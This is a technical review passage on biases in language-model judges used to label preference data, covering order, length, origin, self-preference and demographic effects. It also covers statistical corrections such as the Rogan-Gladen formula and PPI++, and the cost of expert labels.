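*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench, meaning how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer judges were not always better, with 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lean of 0.125, which means that at least a quarter of its verdicts flipped when the replies were swapped. Yet both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability above 0.95, so rerunning them without swapping the replies would not have revealed the lean.

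The direction of position bias depends on the task as well as the judge. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, gave three judges 27,734 pairs of general replies in random order. Gemini 3 Flash picked the second reply 52% of the time, GPT-5.1 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot in both orders for 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders for only 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second text in *BayesJudge* but showed little position bias in the MT-Bench test. Developers therefore have to run the swap test on their own pairs.

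Flip rates can be high even for ordinary tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot replies, eight judges changed an average of 31.4% of their verdicts when the replies swapped positions, and the most stable judge changed 24.4%. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs.

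If replies are shown to the judge in random order, order bias mostly adds random wrong labels. It becomes a systematic preference when the order depends on the source of the replies, for example when a developer always puts the current model's reply first.

PsyCoPref's prompts each contain four numbered replies, so a reply's position may also affect its score. If a developer assigns the numbers at random, the average score should be the same in every position without this bias, so comparing the four averages tests for it without extra requests. With 26,483 messages, a difference of a few hundredths of a point would be detectable. Scoring each reply in all four positions and averaging the results removes the effect of position, but takes four times as many requests.

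For pairs, developers can count a changed verdict as a tie and drop close pairs, as described earlier. Brocai and Becker also found that a judge's consistency on pairs of clearly different quality correlated closely with how well it ranked texts (0.90), while the correlation for consistency on all pairs was much weaker. A judge may therefore be fine if it changes its verdict only on near-ties, but it is a poor choice if it does so when one reply is plainly better.

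### Length

Longer replies have more room to satisfy a rubric, and people comparing answers often prefer the more detailed one. A judge that has learned to associate length with quality may favour longer replies even when the extra words add nothing.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. They correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with each judge's verdict, and none of the 21 correlations exceeded 0.011. They take this as evidence that the bias, which was large in 2023, is largely absent from newer judges.

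That conclusion is probably too strong. The surface-form predictors described earlier matched about two thirds of the human votes on the same benchmark, and the 21 judges matched those votes 79–85% of the time when ties are excluded. It would be surprising if length had almost no connection with their verdicts. A plain correlation also doesn't separate length bias from the effect of answer quality. If the longer answers in a sample happen to be worse, a judge's bias toward longer answers and its preference for better ones can cancel out.

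A controlled test can show whether a judge model scores replies higher just for being longer. The developer takes replies that experts consider good, pads some with repetition and polite filler, and checks with experts that the content has not changed. An unbiased judge should give the padded version the same score or a lower one, since clarity is usually one of the criteria.

With enough expert labels, a developer can also estimate the length effect directly. Wedgwood and colleagues use a version of this formula:

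P(first reply wins) = σ(α + βD + γx)

Here x is the difference in word count, and D records which reply has more of some other feature, such as formality. γ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and β measures how strongly the other feature does when the replies are equally long. The developer fits the formula once to the judge's verdicts and once to the experts' verdicts on the same pairs. A larger γ for the judge means it rewards length more than the experts do. This comparison is fairer than requiring a γ of zero, since experts sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer.

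The results for specialised advice suggest that a judge model's preferences can differ greatly from those of users. On academic questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal answers, while users preferred concise and informal ones. Across the academic and legal questions, it agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On legal questions, it also favoured formal processes over self-help, such as surveillance equipment, and marked down answers that pointed to outside resources. Reddit votes are a poor measure of legal quality, and a lawyer might agree with GPT-5.1 on some of these points. But a model trained on its judgments would learn a distinct style of advice that the developer may not have chosen.

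The simplest remedy is to ask every model in the pool for replies of similar length. The developer can also pair replies only when their lengths are close, or make sure the data contain enough pairs in which the shorter reply wins.

### Human-written and model-written text

Judges may also prefer text that reads as if a language model wrote it. This matters to developers who want to include replies written by therapists, doctors or lawyers in the data. The German hospital audit, published in November 2026, tested for this preference with clinicians.

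The comparison used 35 pairs of discharge summaries. In each pair, a hospital doctor wrote one summary and Qwen3-235B, which was told to match the doctors' format, wrote the other. Four clinicians compared the two on five criteria, such as completeness and clinical usefulness. Six open-weight judge models then compared each pair in both orders.

Between 17% and 34% of the judges' votes flipped when the order of the summaries changed. All six judges flipped towards the model-written summary more often than towards the human one, with odds ratios from 2.6 for gpt-oss-120b to 13.8 for medgemma-27b, a medical model. Pakull and colleagues interpret this as a preference for model-written text.

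The odds ratios seem to measure the effect of order instead. A judge that changes its choice when the two summaries swap places has picked the same slot both times. If the human summary starts in the first slot and moves to the second, every judge that switches to the model summary has picked the first slot twice. The accuracy figures fit this reading, as Medgemma matched the clinicians' majority 54% of the time when the human summary came first and 30% when it came second.

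Averaging over the two orders removes the effect of position and gives better evidence of an origin bias. After averaging, Medgemma and Mistral's Magistral agreed with the clinicians only about 42% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 49%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The clinicians preferred the human summary in 84.6% of comparisons, so the judges either did not detect what the clinicians valued or gave more weight to something in the model's summary.

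Self-preference cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen3-235B judged its own summaries and may have favoured them, but medgemma and Magistral come from other companies and showed a similarly strong bias. Pakull and colleagues suggest that judges share a preference for surface features typical of model-written text. This is plausible, but the study did not isolate those features.

The audit then measured how often the winner would change if a judge model replaced the clinicians. The judge was gpt-oss-120b with worked examples in its prompt, which had raised its accuracy by 14 points. It still changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons, though the interval is wide (27% to 58%) because there were only 35 pairs. A few of these changes were unavoidable because the clinicians declared ties in 8% of comparisons and the judge never did. But always picking the human summary would have changed only about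 15% of winners. On clinical usefulness, the judge changed the winner in more than half of comparisons.

A separate task tested whether judges could find errors in letters that explain cancer findings to patients. Two oncologists had marked the major and critical errors in 710 sections written by Llama 3.3 70B. The judge chosen for this task, Qwen3-235B, missed 10.2% of the errors (interval 5–18%). This was the lowest miss rate of any judge and prompt, but it came with many false alarms. Medgemma missed 87% with the same type of prompt.

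In the discharge summary comparisons, a professional's text can end up labeled "rejected". Out of 1,000 comparisons, the clinicians would have rejected the human text about 74 times, and gpt-oss-120b with examples about 337 times. Training a model on labels from a judge like medgemma, which agreed with the clinicians less than half the time, could on balance push it away from professional writing.

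Overall agreement can hide this bias if most pairs contain two model replies, so the expert check needs a separate agreement figure for pairs with one human reply and one model reply. A rewriting test can then show whether style is the cause. A model rewrites the professional's reply in its own style, and a clinician confirms that the substance is unchanged. If the judge scores the rewrite higher than the original, it is rewarding style.

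*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a review of 134 studies, lists hiding the source, randomizing the order, controlling for length and repeating judgments among the standard remedies for bias. Hiding the source prevents a judge from reacting to a name, but the judge may still react to the style of the text.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a model that was trained on data generated by the judge itself or by a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this effect and studied three relationships between the judge and the model that generates the training data: they are the same model, one was trained from the other or on its outputs, or they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

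In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from the raw versions, before any training to follow instructions, so that the copies would not already have absorbed another model's style. The three original models then judged the trained copies, or students, against one another on two public sets of questions.

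The leakage score compares how two judges see the same contest. Suppose the student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by a fifth:

(60 − 50) / 50 = 20%

The researchers calculate the same excess for Gemini and its student, then average the two. A score of 20% corresponds to win rates of about 60% from the related judge and 40% from the other judge.

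With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score only measures differences between two judges, so it is zero if both are biased towards the same style. The −0.1% therefore doesn't rule out bias in GPT-4o and Llama, and a developer who uses Llama to check GPT-4o's verdicts could miss a bias that both models share.

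The next table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini depended on the relationship.

| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

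Models trained on a judge's answers showed almost the full effect, even when the training went through an intermediate model. This is a problem for developers because companies seldom disclose whose outputs they trained on. The low figure for older related models may partly reflect weaker judging, because the judges in that comparison were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and erratic verdicts pull every win rate towards 50%.

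All these students learned by imitating complete answers. In another experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between two existing replies to each prompt, and the students trained on those choices with DPO. The score fell to 5.2%. This experiment is the closest match to preference data, and it suggests that labels transmit much less of a judge's preferences than full replies do, though it covered only one pair of judges and one small student model. In a procedure like PsyCoPref's, models related to the judge also write some of the replies, so those preferences could be transmitted through full replies as well as labels.

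Much of the effect comes from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges mostly failed to identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time. Asking a judge whether an answer came from a related model is therefore not a useful test for this bias.

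Telling the judge to be impartial is unlikely to help either. On pairs with human labels, Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model than an unrelated one. The difference was 17.8 points with the original prompt and 18.3 after they changed the prompt to counter the bias. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3.

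Newer judges also show signs of favoring models from their own developer. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.1 preferred replies from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI reply, the two replies also differed in how they handled a harmful request, so that difference may explain part of the gap.

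### Judges from the same company

A judge that approves of replies from related models may be lenient toward all replies. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) separated this general leniency from favoritism toward related models. The study took 50 medical conversations from HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply should then notice the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four models replied to each conversation, and the same four judged all 200 replies. The table shows the share of replies that each judge considered appropriate.

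| Model that replied | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other judges approved 70% of them on average. But GPT-5.5's approval rate for other models' replies was also about 5 points higher than the other judges'. Subtracting this from the 16-point gap leaves about 11 points of apparent self-preference. The figure was also 11 for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

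Across all four judges, the favouritism was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Afrasyab tried all 24 ways of matching the four judges with the four models, and the true matching gave the strongest result. The p-value is therefore 1 in 24, the smallest this test can produce. The estimate for GPT-5.5 alone was too uncertain to rule out zero favouritism. Because the study included only one model per company, it cannot distinguish a preference for a company's style from a preference for the judge's own replies.

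GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers enough to change its ranking. When it was the only judge, it appeared to answer with unjustified confidence 14% of the time, the second-best result. With the other three judges, the figure was 30%, which would place it third.

### Why pooling judges may not help

Afrasyab also had clinicians rate 50 of the replies. The stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52% and the other 70%, while the judges approved between 66% and 84%. Combining the judges did not bring them closer to the clinicians. The next table shows the judges' agreement with the stricter clinician.

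| Rule for approving a reply | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 |
| At least two of four judges approve | 0.30 |
| At least three approve | 0.39 |
| All four approve | 0.56 |

Requiring all four judges to approve a reply only matched the best single judge, and the clinician still rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four had approved. The intervals overlap heavily, so the order of the rules is uncertain. The two clinicians agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.47). The deletions were also imperfect, since 14 of the 33 shortened conversations behind these replies could still be answered with the information that remained. Pakull and colleagues independently found no clear benefit from a majority vote of three judges.

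A simple calculation explains why. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

MedJUDGE, an evaluation framework proposed by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, includes a correction for judges that tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between three judges' errors is 0.6, their majority vote is wrong about 11% of the time, and most of the benefit of voting is lost. The 0.6 is an assumption for models from one family, and nobody has measured it for clinical judging. Voting also fails to remove any other bias that the judges share. If all three favour long replies, for example, they may agree because of that preference, and a reader could mistake their agreement for evidence that the verdict is right.

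Pooling judges still helps against a bias specific to one judge, such as GPT-5.5's preference for its own replies, but excluding replies from the judge's model family is cheaper.

### Demographic and language cues

A client's message can reveal their age, sex, ethnicity, religion or how well they write English. A judge may respond to these cues through associations it learned from its training data. Evidence on this is scarce. Only one of the 49 studies in the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues checked for demographic bias.

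The cue does harm when it changes which reply the judge prefers. Scoring every reply to one group more harshly doesn't affect the ranking, because both replies answer the same message. Suppose a client describes being shouted at by a partner. If the judge picks the reply that recommends a safety plan when the client is a woman and the reply that recommends better communication when the client is a man, the trained model will learn to treat the two clients differently.

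To test for this, the developer changes the cue in the message, leaves both replies as they are, and counts how often the winner changes. Verdicts also vary for other reasons, so the developer needs a baseline, such as how often the winner changes after an edit that should be irrelevant, like a different street name. Only changes in excess of that baseline are evidence of bias. Clinicians have to decide beforehand which cues can properly change the better reply, such as pregnancy in a question about a medicine, and which should not, such as a surname.

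The replies in a pair differ in their language, so a judge can mistake unidiomatic English for poor counselling. A developer can check for this by comparing each reply with a better-worded version that has the same content. Results from an English test may not hold for clients who write in other languages. Pakull and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fu and Liu in which judges became less consistent outside English. Their own audit used only German texts, so it cannot show how much of the judges' difficulty came from the language.

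### An exercise with PsyCoPref

In PsyCoPref, replies from models developed outside English-speaking countries had a high rejection rate. The replies may have been worse, as Zhang and colleagues assume when they point out that the institutions behind these models focus on other languages, or GPT-4o may have rejected them for their style. The rejection rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

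The models also differ in age and size. The pool included two Baichuan 2 models from 2023 alongside Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. A useful comparison would test models of similar size and date, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same client messages.

The most informative test is to show such pairs to therapists who don't know which model wrote each reply. The pairs have to be drawn before the score-gap filter is applied, because it keeps only pairs that GPT-4o scored far apart. Suppose the therapists and GPT-4o disagree on 40 of 200 pairs, and in 30 of these only GPT-4o rejected the Qwen reply. Without a bias, the 40 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If the therapists reject the Qwen replies as often as GPT-4o does, lower quality is the better explanation.

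To find the cause of any excess, the developer can then have a model from neither family rewrite both replies in the same plain English, and have a therapist confirm that the advice is unchanged. If GPT-4o's preference shrinks, wording was responsible. The therapists should score the rewritten replies too, because clearer wording may be a real improvement for the client. The formula with a term for length can show whether the Llama replies won mainly because they were longer.

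Adding a second judge is less informative. If a judge from another American company also rejects the Qwen replies, the two judges may have the same bias, as GPT-4o and Llama may in the leakage study. If a Qwen judge reverses the verdicts, at least one judge is biased, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

Researchers could test Zhang and colleagues' explanation by having the models answer the same messages in Chinese and asking Chinese-speaking therapists to compare the replies. If therapists prefer Qwen's replies in Chinese but other models' replies in English, it becomes more credible that the institutions focus on their own language, and GPT-4o's labels would be largely right.

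### Tests and pass marks

MedJUDGE requires bias tests for order, length and scoring scale before anyone uses a judge in healthcare. The scale test checks whether scores change when the judge uses, for example, a 1 to 10 scale instead of 1 to 5. MedJUDGE also calls for tests of self-preference and demographic bias but sets no pass marks for them. The table adds a test for human-written text.

| Bias | Test | Pass mark | Basis for the pass mark |
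|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Judge the same replies in different orders | Under 5% variation in scores (MedJUDGE) | Analogy with tolerances in clinical quality control |
| Rating scale | Score the same replies on two scales and convert | Under 5% variation (MedJUDGE) | The same analogy |
| Length | Correlate score with length among replies of similar quality | Below 0.2 (MedJUDGE) | A statistical convention for small effects |
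| Human or model origin | Compare judge and experts on mixed pairs, then rewrite the human reply | None | None |
| Kinship | Compare with unrelated judges and with experts, after subtracting general leniency | None | None |
| Demographic cues | Change the cue in the message and keep the replies | None in MedJUDGE | None |

None of these pass thresholds is based on evidence that judges below it produce safe labels. Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe theirs as starting points that still need calibration on clinical tasks.

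The 5% limit is also hard to apply to pairwise verdicts because it could refer to either of two measures. If fewer than 5% of winners may change when the two answers swap positions, all six judges in the German audit and all eight in *LLMAdBench* fail. If the first slot's share of wins must stay within five percentage points of 50%, 12 of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested pass. A developer has to state which measure the limit refers to.

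The length limit looks too loose for preference data. If a judge compares pairs of equally good replies that differ in length, a correlation of 0.2 between being longer and winning means that the longer reply wins 60% of the time. With 10,000 such pairs, DPO would learn from 2,000 more wins for the longer reply than for the shorter one.

A measured baseline is a better basis for judging bias than a universal cutoff. To test for position bias, a developer can compare how often the judge's preference flips when the two responses are swapped with how often it flips when the judge reruns them in the same order. For length and origin biases, the natural baseline is how experts decide the same pairs. The acceptable difference should depend on what the label controls, and should be smaller for a reply about stopping lithium than for one about sleeping better.

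## Correcting a judge's figures with a small expert sample

A judge with known biases can still help estimate a rate, such as the share of a model's replies that are safe. The judge labels all the replies, experts label a small sample, and a formula uses the sample to correct the judge's figure. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models.

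### The correction formula

The formula needs two figures about the judge, with the experts' verdicts taken as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of safe replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unsafe replies that it catches. If θ is the true share of safe replies, the judge passes most of these and also passes some unsafe ones by mistake:

reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

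Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies as safe. Experts find that it passes 92% of safe replies and catches 60% of unsafe ones. The corrected safe rate is 0.40 / 0.52, or 77%, so the data contain about 2,300 unsafe replies instead of the 2,000 the judge flagged.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The reported rate changes by J times the change in the true rate, so with a J of 0.52, a ten-point increase in the true rate raises the reported rate by only about five points.

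A low J makes the correction unstable. The estimate falls to 45% if the judge catches only 30% of unsafe replies and rises to 56% if it catches 35%. Even a sample with 100 unsafe replies would measure the 30% only to within about nine points either way, so correction can't make a weak judge's figures reliable. The extreme case is the therapy judge that picked the trained model on every question where the clinicians had a clear preference. Its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

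### What 200 expert labels can show

The uncertainty has three sources: the reported rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Lee and colleagues combine them in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / J²

Here p is the reported rate over n replies, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. The expert sample contains m₁ safe and m₀ unsafe replies. Running the judge on more replies shrinks only the first term, which is already tiny at 10,000 replies. The other two terms shrink only with more expert labels, and dividing by J² magnifies the total.

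The next table applies this to the invented example, assuming the experts labelled 200 random replies. It gives 95% margins in percentage points.

| Method | Judge catches 60% of unsafe replies | Judge catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 77% ± 9.1 | 45% ± 24.5 |
| Experts' 200 labels alone | 77% ± 5.8 | 45% ± 6.9 |
| PPI++ | 77% ± 4.9 | 45% ± 6.6 |

The formula does worse than the labels it relies on because it uses them to measure the judge's errors but not to count how many of the 200 replies were safe.

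PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, uses both:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ is larger for better judges and approaches zero for useless ones, so a weak judge adds little but does little harm. In the example, 200 labels are as useful with the better judge as about 286 without a judge, and with the weaker judge they are as useful as about 216. However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the basic version of the method can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15 labels.

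Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction formula improves on expert labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. Even at 90%, the formula helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, which rules out most datasets where unsafe replies are rare. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a public set of human votes on pairs of replies, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

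The formula removed most of the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge on Chatbot Arena, it brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

### Why the sample must resemble the data

The formula is most useful when the expert labels come from an older or deliberately unbalanced set. If half the replies in that set are unsafe, the rate in the expert labels can't be used to estimate the rate in a dataset where 5% are unsafe, and PPI++ has the same problem. The formula still works as long as the judge wrongly flags the same share of safe replies, and misses the same share of unsafe ones, in both sets. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it stayed accurate when the share of correct answers differed between the two sets, while the alternatives became biased.

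It is a strong assumption that the judge has the same error rates on the expert sample as on the full dataset. A judge may catch most unsafe replies that name a drug dose but few that subtly encourage a delusion. If the expert sample contains mainly the first kind and the dataset mainly the second, the specificity estimated from the sample will be too high and the corrected figure will be wrong. More expert labels of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias.

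*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption. The researchers estimated how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raised similar points. They measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of comments (sensitivity 87.1%, specificity 96.8%) and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Humans had not written both comments in any of the 164 pairs, and the researchers call the transfer to such pairs plausible but untested. There is specific reason to doubt such a transfer in clinical work, since the judges in the German hospital audit favoured model-written summaries over doctors' summaries.

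### One calibration set for several models

Developers often want to compare models, for example before and after training. The judge's error rates may differ between those models, so rates measured once, on a single expert-labelled calibration set, may not apply to all of them.

Suppose that the original and trained models are both safe 77% of the time. The judge catches 60% of the original model's unsafe replies but only 40% of the trained model's, because training has made those replies sound warmer. It therefore rates 80% of the original model's replies as safe and 85% of the trained model's. Correcting both figures with the original model's error rates gives 77% and 86%. The correction divides the gap by J, so it turns a false improvement of five points into one of nine.

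*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. It used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true lead in accuracy was 4.8 points. The table shows each method's estimate of that lead, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
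| Judge's raw figures | −12.7 (−17 to −8) | −11.5 (−17 to −6) |
| Formula, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −21.8 (−34 to −12) |
| Formula, separate calibration | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | +13.7 (+4 to +22) |

Shared calibration increased the error in the judge's raw figures, and its intervals still showed the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Separate calibration removed this false confidence, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right model the higher score but overestimated its lead.

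Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. In biology they clearly did. With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In mathematics, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, yet shared calibration still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the models were almost tied. Finding no clear difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration between models. The check also requires expert labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

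### Corrected totals and uncorrected labels

A corrected rate does not show which labels are wrong. In the first example, the formula shows that the judge passed about 920 unsafe replies and rejected about 620 safe ones, but not which replies those were. DPO trains on individual pairs, so changing the reported rate from 80% to 77% leaves every error in the training data.

The corrected figure can help a developer decide whether a dataset is good enough to use or whether a new judge prompt has improved it. Repairing the labels requires finding the bad ones, and experts have time to read only a limited number of pairs.

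### What expert time costs

Zhang and colleagues paid each PsyCoPref therapist $1,500 for about 25 hours of work. The fee covered checking 200 labels, comparing 200 pairs of replies from the trained model and GPT-4o, and scoring a sample of the trained model's replies in detail. If each therapist did all of this, each item took roughly three minutes and cost $3. At that rate, having one therapist check all 34,329 training pairs would cost about $103,000.

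Legal expertise can cost far more. Yang and colleagues estimate that the 242 hours lawyers spent on *JudgmentBench*, some of them pro bono, were worth $48,500. They value the time of lawyers from partner law firms at $1,000 an hour and that of the other lawyers at $125, so about 21 hours at the higher rate make up over 40% of the total. If all the time were valued at $125 an hour, the total would be about $30,000, and a typical comparison would cost about $4 and a typical rubric score about $10. The comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers favoured the longer answer.

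Writing criteria costs more than applying them. In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had three experts each write a model answer and a rubric for every question in a Chinese legal benchmark, and paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per question. The 872 questions cost about $154,000, or $177 each. At that price, writing criteria for PsyCoPref's 529 crisis and safety messages would cost about $94,000, compared with the $5,300 estimated earlier for ten-minute checklists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) budgets 125 to 250 expert hours for a test of 250 legal prompts.

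### Random samples and oversampling

A random sample gives an estimate of the overall error rate without any assumptions about the judge, but it contains few crisis messages. Developers can oversample these messages and then weight the results to match how often they occur, as in the expert spot-check described earlier.

Oversampling by the judge's verdict can distort the correction. If the experts in the first example read 100 replies that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, they would find about 88 safe replies among those passed and 31 among those failed. Because the sample contains too many failed replies, the judge appears to catch 86% of unsafe replies instead of 60%. Putting the sample's figures into the correction formula gives a "corrected" rate of about 110%.

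Weighting each group by its share of the full dataset gives the correct estimate, 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 31%, or about 77%. The margin of error is about 5 points, slightly smaller than with 200 random labels. The experts also find about 81 unsafe replies with this sample instead of 46, which gives the developer more examples of what the judge gets right and wrong.

### Sending uncertain cases to experts

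Experts could review only the cases where the judge's confidence is lowest, but this works only if low confidence predicts errors. An expert label helps if confidence is low because the judge lacks information about what experts would decide. If it is low because experts disagree among themselves, one more label does little to resolve the case.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two by fitting a statistical model to labels a developer already has. On a public dataset of human disagreement about what sentences imply, choosing cases by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, for the same number of labels. But choosing the cases with the fewest labels worked just as well. Lail also found that a judge's stated confidence did not predict its error, so it would be a poor way to pick cases.

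Other signals of uncertainty help a little. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a fast judge handled every item first and sent uncertain ones to a stronger model. For one of these fast judges, Kev-4B, the signal combined several score margins, and the system always sent an item on if swapping the order of the replies changed the verdict. This beat sending the same number of randomly chosen items by 1.5 to 5 points. But on one benchmark, the system had to send 80% of items to the stronger judge to come within a point of its accuracy. If experts replaced the stronger model, they would have to read most of the data.

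The evidence for medicine is also discouraging. As a filter for incomplete medical answers, judges' scores worked no better than a random selection.

Disagreement between experts may be a better signal. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had two physicians mark each of 18,000 short exam answers as correct or incorrect. Another physician rated the questions where the first two had left at least one answer without a majority. The extra ratings settled 2,537 of the 2,770 unresolved answers (91.6%) but created 120 new ties, and a majority of three can still be wrong. Because the extra physician rated all five answers to each of these questions, the additional work covered nearly two fifths of the 18,000 answers. Rating only the unresolved answers would have cut that to about 15%.

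### Letting judges abstain

A judge could also decline to give a verdict and leave the case to an expert. Philipp and colleagues let ten physicians and nine judge models abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. The two judges that agreed most with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, did not abstain on any of 19,000 answers.

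The two judges that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, agreed least with the physicians, and their abstention rates did not clearly rise with difficulty. The test deliberately included many hard questions, so the physicians' rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. The study did not test whether sending the abstentions to physicians would have caught more errors.

A developer can instead make the judge abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. Experts label a sample, which the developer uses to set the threshold so that the upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a target, such as 5%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) develops a method of this kind for fact-checking, in which an uncertain judge can look up evidence before deciding whether to abstain. The developer can accept fewer verdicts within the limit when the judge is weaker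 or the task is harder.

Such a limit applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole. If 2% of them concern crisis messages, the judge could get all of those wrong and still meet a 5% target. Abstention also leaves fewer difficult cases in the training data, unless experts label the ones the judge declines.

### Screening judges without expert labels

Before paying experts, a developer can check a judge for faults that can be found without them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) did this for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. Three judges that can run on local hardware and two commercial ones scored 1,200 replies from two small models on seven qualities. The researchers checked for unusable scores, compared the local judges with the commercial ones, and tested whether judges favoured related models and whether the choice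 of judge changed which model won.

The checks showed that 8% of Qwen3.8-27B's scores were not values on the scale, and that GPT-6.1 Sol gave every reply full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets. The team also found 35 replies that ran to the length limit, mostly with repeated or invented text. GPT-6.1 Sol rated these slightly more complete than the normal replies in the same sets (0.81 against 0.78), and Granite 4.2 30B rated them almost as relevant (0.98 against 0.99).

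Comparing judges with one another is less informative. A local judge met the standard for a quality such as safety if its rank correlation with the commercial judges was not clearly lower than their correlation with each other. On safety, the two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had a correlation of only 0.34, so a local judge could meet that standard while ranking the replies quite differently from both. Judges could also agree closely because they share a bias. DeShong and colleagues stress that these stages cannot validate a judge, and no dental expert has graded the replies.

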